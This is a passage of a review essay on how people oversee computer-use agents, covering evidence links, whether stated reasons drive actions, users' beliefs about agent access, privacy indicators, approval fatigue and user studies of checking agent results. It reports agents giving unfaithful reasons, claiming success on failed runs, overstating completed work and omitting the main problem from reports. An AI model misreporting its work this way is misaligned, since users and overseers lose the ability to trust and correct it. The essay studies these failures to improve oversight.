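Eight models tried this with the original record and with the organised version. All eight cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often with the organised version, and their success rates ranged from 37% to 61%, compared with 34% to 55% with the original. Even the best model cited none of the right evidence in 39% of the sessions. Models did worse on long records. For three of them, the average rate with the original record fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third. The organised version raised the rate for the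 longest third by about 11 points.

Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent's checks of an online service had passed, but the record contained only a stored response from an earlier request. With the added review, Codex disclosed that it had not verified the live connection. Without the review, it did not disclose the main problem in any of the five tasks. The five tasks were selected cases, and no experiment tested whether the method helped people understand the agent's work better.

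A monitor of this kind could help the teacher more than a link on every sentence, because it could report that two different scores for Dana had appeared on the screen and that the agent had used 71. It would first have to work with screenshots, which these tests did not cover.

### One stream of text, or pictures as well?

Programmers who use agents in a terminal already see reasons and actions together. De Masi (2026) argues in *Terminal Is All You Need* that this helps explain why so many coding agents use text. In one example, an agent reports a missing check on line 42 of a file, shows a proposed change, asks for approval and then reports the test results. The same stream of text serves as conversation, explanation, record and approval prompt.

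De Masi sees two further advantages in text interfaces. Language models already work in text, so they don't have to translate their plans into screen positions, and people can now give instructions in ordinary language without memorising commands. A graphical interface needs deliberate design to offer the same benefits. De Masi proposes a permanent log of every click, notes that show the agent's reasons beside the elements they concern, and a plan that users can edit before the agent carries it out.

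This argument comes from a workshop paper and wasn't tested in an experiment. The 12% success rate quoted in the paper for agents that use graphical interfaces comes from a 2024 benchmark paper, so it is poor evidence about current agents. The point about records is stronger, because "line 42" is an address the user can look up, at least until someone edits the file, whereas a position on the screen may refer to something else after one scroll. But the model still writes both the reason and the command, and putting them in one stream doesn't prove that the reason led to the command.

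Text also leaves out things that people need to see, and De Masi accepts that spatial and visual tasks require more than text. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which concerns agents that write software with a visual interface, gives the example of a program with moving gears. The agent has to connect the gears as an imported drawing specifies. The program's text report describes its current model, and the permitted code tests don't expose the drawing, so someone checking the agent's work has to look at the drawing itself. The teacher could face a simpler version of this problem if the PDF contained a crossed-out 65 with a handwritten 68 beside it, because the extracted text might contain only the 65.

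Combining visual evidence with direct reads of files and databases seems to work better than using only one of them. Checking a claim about layout requires an image, while checking that the agent saved a file requires access to the file. In the VeriCUA experiments, adding visual evidence improved the judgments more than repeating the same checks did. Adding direct reads let the system decide more cases without accepting more false claims of success.

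### Do stated reasons reflect what drove the action?

A stated reason can link to the right part of the screen even if that part played no role in the agent's decision. Agents often violate both conditions that *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) sets for a faithful step: the agent must base its response on the interface and the instruction, and its action must match its stated reason.

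Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, tested whether phone agents' actions matched their stated reasons. They knew the correct action for each step and used a model to infer which action the agent's reason implied. In 14 of 18 combinations of agent and test set, agents more often acted wrongly after a correct reason than correctly after a wrong one. Larger agents had fewer mismatches, but even the largest acted wrongly after a correct reason in more than 10% of steps.

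These figures may overstate how often the reasons were correct, because the model that interpreted them also saw the screen and could sometimes have worked out the correct action without the reasons. The opposite mismatch is worse for someone reading a trace, because the agent acts correctly but gives the user a wrong explanation. Dong and colleagues suggest that some agents learn shortcuts from the screen to the action and ignore their own reasoning.

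To find out what caused an answer, researchers have to change one input and see whether the answer changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, gave models a screenshot together with the text structure of the page. They then edited one label in the text and left the picture alone. In one case the screenshot showed a control labelled "Reservations" while the text called it "Budget Truck". Let *C* be the set of cases in which a model reads the label correctly from the screenshot alone. The main measure is

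PFG = (cases in *C* where the model gives the edited label) / (all cases in *C*)

The Perception–Fusion Gap (PFG) is 0 when a model always keeps to what it can read in the screenshot. On 120 web cases, seven models scored from 0.30 to 0.75, with OpenAI's gpt-5.4 at 0.51. Two people who received both the screenshot and the text followed the edited label 3% of the time.

In one model, the researchers also erased the conflicting value from the model's internal input. The model then went back to the label in the picture in 63% of the cases where it had followed the text. Erasing an equal amount of random text had this effect in only 3%. This is strong evidence, which a trace or screenshot log could not provide, that the edited label caused the wrong answers.

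The same error happens on unedited pages. Zhang and colleagues collected 42 cases in which a clock, counter or price changed after the software had captured the page's text but before it took the screenshot. Four open models gave the outdated value in 38% to 88% of these cases. If an online gradebook changed in the same way, a link to the screenshot would show the mismatch, but a link to the captured text would make the old score look well supported. The interface should therefore name the source it links to, and compare the screenshot with the text when it has both.

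The models' reports about themselves were partly reliable. Each model had to name the source of its answer, and the frontier model never named the screenshot when it had followed the text. In a separate test, gpt-5.4 had to click the element with a given label. It clicked the wrong one in 65% of cases when its stated belief matched the text, and in 26% when it matched the picture. The stated belief therefore helped predict what the model would do, but only partly.

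Training may contribute to the problem. *GUI-Libra* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to write reasoning for actions that are already known, and the prompt asks for a first-person explanation that doesn't mention the known action. *ANCHOR* (2026) also has a model fill in missing reasons for recorded steps. An agent trained on such examples practices writing plausible reasons, but the reasons in the examples played no part in choosing the actions. The agent's later reasons may still be true, but a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how it made its choice.

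### What a link can repair

Evidence links are most useful for catching misreadings and unsupported claims. If the agent says that the PDF lists 71 for Dana, the teacher can follow a link to Dana's row and see 64. The teacher can then correct the cell without knowing whether the agent misread the PDF or copied the number from the e-mail.

To prevent similar mistakes, a developer needs to know what caused this one. The developer could give the agent the same task on a copy of the spreadsheet, with the e-mail preview masked, and see whether it still types 71. The test would need several runs because a model can act differently each time. This would take far more computation than displaying a link, so it is better suited to investigating a serious or repeated error than to checking every cell.

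Links also can't show what the agent's explanation leaves out. Suppose the agent had typed 64 and linked it to Dana's row in the PDF. The sentence, the region and the cell would all match, and the teacher would have no reason to look further. But the colleague's e-mail gives 71 as the re-marked score, so 64 may be out of date.

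## What do users believe an agent can see and do?

The teacher will look for the source of a wrong score only where they think the agent could have found it. If they never approved the mail program and so believe the agent can't see the mail window, they won't suspect the e-mail preview when a 71 appears in Dana's row.

There is little direct evidence of what users believe an agent can see and do. Many of the 15 people interviewed for PrivWeb had no clear idea what agents collected. The most detailed study of the subject asked what people would like an agent to show them, rather than what they believed it could see or do. Research on older technology, such as webcam lights and phone permissions, provides some indirect evidence.

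### The Apple and Carnegie Mellon taxonomy

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, began with nine agents announced in 2024 and 2025, including Claude's computer use tool, OpenAI's Operator and Google's Project Mariner. They watched demonstration videos and tried each available agent for 30 minutes. From their notes they drew up a list of design decisions, which they then revised after interviews with eight designers, engineers and researchers at a large technology company. The final taxonomy has 21 subcategories in four categories:

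| Category | Subcategories | What the designer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| User query | 7 | How people phrase requests, and how the agent handles ambiguous or unsafe ones |
| Explainability of agent activities | 6 | How to present actions, reasoning, plans and progress |
| User control | 4 | How people interrupt the agent, approve risky steps and recover from errors |
| User mental model and expectations | 4 | How people learn about the agent's abilities, scope and risks |

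The first version was based on looking at products and had no category for mental models. That category appeared only after the interviews, perhaps because the products explained so little about what an agent could access.

The subcategory "scope of the agent" covers the parts of the interface the agent can access and control, whether in one application, across the device or beyond it, along with outside tools and services. The designer has to communicate this scope and let the user change it. "UI context" covers how well the user knows the program the agent is working in, which of the program's features limit the agent, and how to tell the agent's actions from the user's. "Visibility of agent activities" covers both the marks that show where the agent acts and whether the user can review its history later.

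No subcategory is specifically about what the agent received at each step. The closest entries are about the personal data it can access and the knowledge sources it consulted. A designer could work through the whole list, build one display for permissions and another for clicks, and still not show the teacher that the screenshot included the mail preview.

### Twenty people and a hidden researcher

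Cheng and colleagues then ran a Wizard-of-Oz study with 20 people from one large technology company. Fourteen were engineers, three were designers and three were product managers, and all had at least read about computer-use agents or watched a demonstration. They typed requests into a chat window and watched a pointer carry them out on Airbnb or Apple's online shop. A researcher in another room controlled the pointer, and participants could press a button to interrupt it.

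Some tasks were designed to go wrong. On Airbnb, the "agent" had to find a trip to Springfield without knowing which Springfield, got stuck in a loop looking for waterfront homes, and selected the wrong dates. On Apple's site, it opened a customer service chat when the participant wanted advice about a warranty.

The researchers sorted 612 remarks into the taxonomy's subcategories and needed no new ones. This is weak confirmation of the taxonomy, because they had designed the tasks around it and began sorting with its subcategories already defined.

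Participants wanted to decide which applications and kinds of data the agent could see. One engineer compared this to a phone application asking for access to folders or contacts. A designer wanted to exclude some applications entirely, such as the one with their health information, and to have the system explain when and why it would use each of the others. A product manager worried that an agent would start in the browser and then get "free run of your system", and wanted to approve any added access during the task, for example before the agent turned on the microphone. Another product manager asked for a visual sign showing which windows the agent could work in and which it must not touch.

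Claude's approval prompts and hidden windows already do some of what participants asked for. But nobody in the study used a working display of the agent's scope, so we can't tell whether an outline or a list would have given people correct beliefs. The paper also quotes only one person for each request. The participants were technology workers, who know that a program may be able to leave the browser and reach the rest of the system. People who have never thought of this wouldn't know to ask for a prompt when it happens.

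One designer wanted to see the agent scroll through a list of rentals, because then they would know that "it's only looked at these six". This assumes that the agent sees what the user sees. The assumption was correct in the study, where a hidden researcher played the agent and read the same screen as the participant. It could be wrong with a real agent, which may observe more or less than the user's screen shows. A Wizard-of-Oz study can't expose this misunderstanding, because the researcher does see what the participant sees.

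Participants valued being able to watch the agent, and one said that it gave "a perception that human still have control". But they expected to watch little, since an agent would save hardly any time if they had to watch it. An engineer pointed out that the interrupt button was not enough for a user who wasn't looking. How closely people wanted to follow the agent also depended on how well they knew the program. One would want an agent to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time, even though little was at stake. The teacher might want a detailed display for a new online gradebook and almost none for a familiar spreadsheet. However, people who don't know a program are also the least able to judge which details matter.

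### Trying out different designs

A related paper first posted in October 2025, *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* by Liang, Barik and colleagues, uses the same taxonomy and 20-person study, but its new material is about the people who design agents. It reports reviewing eleven agents instead of nine, apparently because it counts UI-TARS and AutoGLM once for each platform they run on.

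Liang and colleagues asked 12 people, six of them experts on agents, what a tool for making prototypes should do. They then built AgentUXlab, which lets a designer set up an agent's behaviour on a website without writing code and run it in a browser. Fourteen people with backgrounds in AI design tried it. Among other things, they needed help structuring the many choices.

This reveals little about users' beliefs, because the participants designed displays rather than relying on them. But working prototypes could avoid the main weakness of the Wizard-of-Oz study. Researchers could give two groups the same working agent with different displays of its scope and test what each group thinks the agent can see.

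### Teams, offices and building sites

In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees about how they think about agents. Eight had technical jobs and five had other jobs, and all of them built or used tools in which several AI agents work together. The researchers mapped each person's ideas and looked for themes across the maps.

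Four comparisons stood out: a team of experts, a business with a front and a back office, a building site with a plumber and an electrician, and a personal assistant who visits the specialist shops in a large store. The last three all came from one participant, so the range of opinion is narrower than it looks. Other participants compared agents to software components, small functions with one input and a predictable output. That comparison doesn't fit agents that behave unpredictably, and participants described agents that got stuck in loops or passed errors on to one another.

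These comparisons all describe how the work is divided, but not what each agent can read. An electrician on a building site doesn't see the owner's letters. A user who thinks of an agent this way may expect it to see only what its job requires, even though the software may be sending it a screenshot of the whole desktop. This is a guess, because Naik and colleagues asked how and when people used the tools and what the tools could do, not which files or windows the agents received. Most of the tools also weren't designed to operate a screen. Still, some of the participants, who built such systems for a living, complained that the agents worked like black boxes.

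### How researchers measure a mental model

A good mental model lets a person predict what a system will do, simulate it in their head and recognise its limits, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review. Researchers usually learn what someone's model contains through structured interviews or by asking questions while the person works on a task.

There are many other methods. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, in a proposal for a 2027 workshop called *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, sort them into four families:

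- The researcher asks questions, in an interview or a questionnaire with open answers.
- The participant thinks aloud or explains the system to someone else.
- The participant answers comprehension questions or predicts what the system will do.
- The participant draws the system or sorts cards that describe it.

The proposal builds on a 2026 review by Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy of 88 empirical studies of mental models in human–AI interaction. Sanchez and colleagues argue that results from different methods are hard to compare because each method assumes something different about what a mental model is. A person might draw a convincing diagram of an agent and still fail to predict that it will read a file. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list files that their version-control software should leave out. In the proposal's example of such a mistake, someone who believes that a coding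 agent can't read the listed files may unknowingly send passwords to an outside company.

People's behaviour can also reveal beliefs that they don't put into words. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues this about recorded moves in games. It also cites research on a word-guessing game in which people tended to revise their ideas about an AI after it did something unexpected. But when an agent receives a private e-mail in a screenshot and does nothing with it, the user sees nothing unexpected and has no reason to revise a wrong belief about what the agent can see.

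A prediction test seems the best fit for computer-use agents, because researchers can check the answers against the log of observations. A researcher could show the teacher the desktop and ask whether the agent could quote the subject line of the colleague's e-mail, or the last score on the PDF's second page. The researcher would have to count the two kinds of error separately, because a teacher who wrongly thinks the agent can't see the e-mail may expose private information, while one who wrongly thinks it has read the second page may accept an incomplete spreadsheet. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Naik and colleagues ran such a test.

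### Do people notice signs of access?

A display can correct a wrong belief only if the user notices the display. The evidence on small indicators is discouraging. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) gave 98 people laptops with a blue light beside the webcam and told them the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. While they read, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a talk, the webcam recorded for ten seconds and the light came on. Both happened again while they answered questions on paper in front of the laptop.

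When people were asked afterwards whether anything unexpected had happened, 28% mentioned the light from the computer task and nobody mentioned it from the paper task. The figures rose to 45% and 5% when people could pick the light from a list of possible events. The recordings supported these answers, as about 49% of people had looked towards the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper task.

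In a second experiment with 81 people, who watched the talk and then did the paper task, some also received a much larger warning. A translucent red camera flashed three times across the whole screen, then shrank into a corner and kept blinking. These are the results for the talk:

| Participants who | Light only (37 people) | Light and red camera (44 people) |
|---|---|---|
| mentioned the indicator unprompted | 16% | 66% |
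| picked the indicator from a list | 41% | 93% |
| picked "the webcam began recording" | 38% | 25% |

Nearly everyone saw the red camera, but only a quarter reported that the webcam had recorded them, and the difference from the light alone was not statistically significant. Several people remembered only red arrows or shapes. Some may have known what the camera meant but ticked just one box, although the instructions allowed several.

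Phones have a similar problem. Since version 12, Android has shown a coloured mark at the top of the screen when an application uses the camera or microphone. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators* (Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2023), 122 Android users carried out tasks in simulated versions of WhatsApp, Messenger, Spotify and Twitter. The applications used the camera or microphone for an obvious reason in some tasks, such as taking a picture, and without any need in others, such as looking for a song. The indicator made no statistically significant difference to whether people knew about the access. In a follow-up with 38 people, a larger and more explicit indicator did significantly better than the standard one.

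*Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android* (Guerra, Milanese and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eye movements of 29 students as privacy indicators appeared for eight seconds during quizzes and games. The students often didn't look at the standard indicator, especially during the games, which demanded more of their attention.

Those who do notice a small mark have to guess what it means. In *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, one participant thought the orange dot that shows the microphone is active was a wifi symbol, because it appeared near the real wifi symbol. Another connected it with the dots in Microsoft Teams that show whether a colleague is available. A few examples from one group can't show how common such mistakes are, but both guesses are reasonable for a coloured dot with no label.

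These percentages don't apply directly to agents. The webcam came on without warning, while someone who has just given an agent a task expects it to be active. A glowing border around a shared window also stays on much longer than ten seconds, which gives people more time to notice it but also to start ignoring it. Still, people absorbed in one thing miss small signals about another. Almost none of the people who were writing on paper in the webcam study saw the light, and a teacher marking essays on paper while an agent works is in much the same position.

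Agents are also harder to understand than webcams. A webcam is either on or off, but an agent's ability to see a window is separate from its ability to act in it. The new indicator in the macOS menu bar shows only part of what an agent can see and do, even to someone who notices it and knows what it is for.

### Do people read permission requests?

Users have to respond to a permission request before continuing, so they don't need to glance at a particular corner of the screen to notice it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied whether people read such requests. At the time, Android listed everything an application could access on the last page before installation, and the user could only accept the whole list or cancel.

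In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed something. The researchers also watched people install a coupon application on their own phones and then asked what had been on the page. Of 24 people, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew they were there, and ten didn't know the page listed permissions. Three of those who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped.

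Reading the permissions would not have helped everyone. In the survey, each person answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 3% got all three right. Many wrong answers were partly right but overstated or understated what the permission allowed. The large headings seem to have misled people. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it allowed charges to their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who knew it allowed calls.

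Even the researchers misjudged the camera permission. When they wrote their question about it, they assumed it covered taking pictures but not the phone's existing photos. They later discovered that any application could view or change those photos without permission. A person who had read and understood every line would still have been wrong about which applications could see their pictures. A Mac user today can be misled in a similar way, because the settings don't show access granted through an Open dialog.

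More encouragingly, a fifth of the people in the laboratory could describe a specific occasion when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Many also relied on other people's judgment. Nearly all read user reviews, and about a quarter had learned from some kind of review what a permission meant or why an application requested it.

Agents differ from those phones in ways that should help. Claude requests access to an application when it needs it, so the user can connect the request with the task and refuse it without giving up the agent. "Spreadsheet" is also easier to understand than "read phone state and identity". But the problem with headings remains, because people who approve "Finder" may think only of a window with folders in it. The results of Felt and colleagues also give no reason to expect most of them to read Anthropic's warning.

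### Approval by habit

Agents also ask for permission far more often than phones did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In August 2026, the company reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of the program's permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

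People could read every request and still approve 97% of them, because most requests are harmless. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence of whether people read them. The testers worked on programming tasks in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. At one point in each session, the text of a prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know that nothing dangerous would run.

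Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own files, who might be more careful. But even a much more careful group could miss most of the dangerous commands.

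The experiment tested shell commands, which even programmers find hard to read. A prompt that names a mail program is much easier to judge. It also appears once per application in a session, not dozens of times, so fatigue should be milder. No comparable experiment has measured how many teachers would allow a request for the mail program in place of one for the spreadsheet.

Habitual approval also affects what people know about an agent's access. An interface can list five applications that a user approved by clicking "Allow", but the user may not be able to name them. In a study by Felt and colleagues, ten of the 24 participants didn't know that they had ever seen Android's permissions, although they had accepted them each time they installed an application.

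According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This doesn't show that users check what access a plan needs, since they may reject it because they dislike the approach. But they evidently read plans closely enough to disagree with them, so a plan is a promising place to list the windows and websites an agent will use. Claude in Chrome already lists the websites in its plans.

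In late October 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions in most of its Claude applications, on individual and team plans. Users who keep that setting will see fewer requests. The requests worked poorly as a safeguard, but each one also showed users what the agent was about to do. Without them, users have to work that out from the rest of the interface.

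## Do these displays help people find the agent's mistakes?

People who answer fewer permission requests do more of their checking after the agent reports that it has finished. The teacher comes back to a full column of scores and has to decide whether to accept it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how well people make this kind of decision. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

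All three studies used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent can browse the web, run code and handle files inside a sealed-off container. Half of its original display is a text trace with the task, the plan, each action, a summary after each group of actions and a final answer. The other half shows the browser live and keeps screenshots. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot, which is a simple kind of evidence link.

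### Wrong results with a full trace

The first study had people run three tasks at the same time to divide their attention. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got a wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts.

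In the one failure on the pizza task, the participant had also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The browser was part of the same display, so the participant could have found the mistake by counting the items in the cart.

The other errors were harder to see. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the examples in the appetizer section. In six of the aquarium attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching then.

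Some people saw a problem but accepted it. One noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another got five of the six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. The failure counts therefore don't measure how often people overlooked an error. But participants also found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else.

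### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The cited summary gave the answer and the reasons for it in a short text with underlined phrases. The third design, called a specification, had two lists. One was a checklist of requirements, such as limiting a search for a Friday train ticket to Fridays. The other contained the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying a museum membership doesn't want to bring guests. Clicking any of the three displays opened screenshots with the relevant part highlighted in yellow, and the full trace was always available.

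| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments of wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgments of right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The first row corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each design also had its own three tasks, so the errors in the requirements list's tasks may have been easier to find. The ranking is a reason to test that design further, but it supports little else.

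When people accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart of the aquarium task might have boxes for opening the website, finding the prices, multiplying by four visits and comparing the totals. A careful person would follow the same steps. But the agent invented the youth price while carrying out the second step, and someone who checked only the boxes would not see that.

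Looking at the agent's process exposed some errors. One participant noticed that the agent had skipped the step of checking whether a reviewer had a child. People struggled when a display showed too little of the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the requirements list, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the cited summary. On average they liked the requirements list best and the original trace least, but the eight people who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put the original trace first because of its detail.

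Evidence could also mislead people. One person who accepted a wrong answer said the display contained the information they would have relied on themselves. Others opened one screenshot and ignored the rest.

### The linked interface

The third study linked the requirements list to the trace. Below the agent's answer, each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Small icons beside each requirement and assumption represented the supporting screenshots, text or code. Clicking an icon scrolled the trace and the screenshots to the evidence and highlighted it. Clicking a highlight led back to the list. Users could also magnify a screenshot or open the website it came from.

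Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the old trace and its plain screenshots. Half the answers were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays. The agent ran on GPT-5. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, all answers | 73% | 77% |
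| Time taken when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgments out of 48 with the old display and 37 with the new one. The averages for the smaller groups imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two right answers with the old one and none with the new one. In this sample, then, the new display helped people find mistakes faster but did not help them find more.

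Participants liked the links and highlights, and many relied heavily on the requirements, but they found the interface crowded and slow to learn. Several redid the task themselves in the browser, which few people would do at home when using an agent to save time. Redoing the task may have narrowed the difference between the displays.

### How much twelve people can show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the scores. For two separate groups of judgments, a close approximation is

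*g* = (1 − 3 / (4ν − 1)) × (*M*₂ − *M*₁) / *s*

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages with the old and new displays, *s* is the pooled standard deviation, and ν is the total number of judgments minus two. The first factor corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. There were 11 wrong acceptances with each display, so ν is 20 and the correction is 0.96. The confidence ratings differ by 1.18 points and *s* is 1.34, which gives a *g* of 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

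A *g* from so few judgments is very uncertain, so each one comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well:

| Effect of the new display | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when rejecting a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

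The study did not find an improvement in accuracy, but it doesn't rule one out, because the interval runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. Even the time saving might be zero.

The rise in misplaced confidence is worrying, but on its own this study would be weak evidence for it. It is the only one of the study's nine effects whose 95% interval excludes zero, and it does so by only 0.01. If the display had no effect and the nine results were independent, at least one interval would still exclude zero 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). The calculation for this effect also treats the 22 judgments as coming from 22 people, although some participants contributed more than one.

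### Ticks that repeat the agent's claims

The researchers prepared the highlights, ticks and crosses by hand, and deliberately followed the agent's account even where it was false. If the agent reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, they gave that requirement a green tick. Under this rule, the customer with two items in the cart would have seen a tick beside "three items added".

This makes the result hard to generalise. An interface that checked each claim against the screen might have helped people catch more errors, because it would have shown crosses in place of some ticks. But an automatic version could also add errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that false ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. One participant complained that the agent never seemed less than "100% confident" in a ticked requirement.

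An agent's own account is a poor basis for ticking off its work. *CURA* (2026), which describes an alarm system for computer-use agents, reports that the agent claimed success at the end of 90% of the failed runs in its tests and never declared a failure. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs of what the agents had done, using a collection of 5,851 sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Even a good summary leaves out most actions, but the share mentioned was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so users can't treat a report that mentions few actions as a warning sign.

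A second model could check the agent's claims, but it may accept too many unsupported ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model compare claims with the log, then checked 99 of those claims by hand. They found 63 unsupported, and the model had accepted 37 of those. They had picked the sample to include each kind of verdict, so these numbers aren't a general error rate, but the model made enough errors that the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

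Checking the final state of the computer works better than checking the agent's account of what it did. In experiments in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking whether an action had achieved its intended effect reduced incorrect final claims by 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs. The reduction was 52 points in the 27 pairs where the agent had completed only part of a task and overstated what it had done, as with the shopping cart. The check made no improvement for a GPT model that was already cautious about claiming success. In the shopping cart case, such a check would only need to count the items in the cart before the agent wrote its report.

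### What the agent did not find or check

A list of steps shows only what the agent did, but many of the errors in the first study were omissions. The agent had not scrolled to a section, found a price or considered whether the family were state residents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that traces also show what the agent looked for but didn't find, which sources it never opened, where it gave up on an approach and which other choices were possible. An agent could also try several routes and report a range of answers.

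The question marks and the list of assumptions are a first attempt at helping people find the agent's mistakes. One participant in the second study ranked the requirements list first because "it showed what it seemed to be unable to find", while the flowchart and the cited summary made the agent seem more confident than was justified.

For the teacher, the list could include "unknown: page 2 of the PDF not opened" and "assumed: the PDF has the latest scores, although an e-mail on the screen gives Dana 71". The second entry would let the teacher see that Dana's score of 64 may be out of date even though it is correctly linked to the PDF, which an evidence link alone cannot show.

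A list of assumptions also helps when people disagree about what a correct answer is. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. No checking model could have settled this. Asking about every such choice would exhaust the user, so the researchers suggest interrupting for the important ones and listing the rest.

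Users may find it hard to tell whether the list of assumptions is complete. Every participant in the third study felt at least once that the agent hadn't been thorough enough, and one said they could check particular facts but not whether the search had covered everything. Two participants were suspicious when the interface listed few assumptions or none, but a busier user might take a short list as a sign that little needs checking.

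Current models would also leave out a lot. Sun and colleagues, who tested models as monitors of coding agents, also removed conditions from the written requirements of software projects and asked the models to find choices in the code that the requirements no longer covered. One such choice, how to score unanswered questions, can reverse a ranking. The best of eight models reached an F1 score of 0.56. The models did not have to find assumptions hidden in a series of screenshots, which may be harder.

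### The same pattern with a web agent

The closest comparison is a test of HANSEL, the tool that reopens the web pages behind an agent's answer. Zhang and colleagues had 14 people at a university check eight finished web tasks, half of which had wrong answers. On the tasks they judged correctly, people took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with an ordinary chat display that linked to its sources. They could read the full log in both conditions.

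Participants' accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, which was not statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, accuracy rose from 61% to 68%, or from 17 to 19 correct results out of 28. The test was harder than Microsoft's because participants had to supply the right answer themselves. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale (*p* < .001).

Both teams found that people checked faster and were more confident but not clearly more accurate, even though the agents and displays differed. This agreement makes the Microsoft result on confidence more believable than its interval alone would, although Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for wrong acceptances. False ticks can't explain HANSEL's result, because HANSEL had none and took people to the live pages. Some HANSEL users checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, the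 same habit that misled people with the flowchart.

Users also have trouble checking the agent while it works. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants who oversaw an agent through a text panel and a live view said they switched between the two and often missed actions as the screen changed. Sidekick halved the errors left in a spreadsheet, but it also paused the agent and replayed its work.

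### Knowing what to look for

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found that people answered questions about a coding agent's work much more accurately with VibeTrace, which draws the agent's steps as a branching diagram and marks failed steps in red. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about ten recorded sessions, half with VibeTrace and half with the agent's ordinary terminal log. They got 95% right with the diagram and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question with the diagram and 100 with the log.

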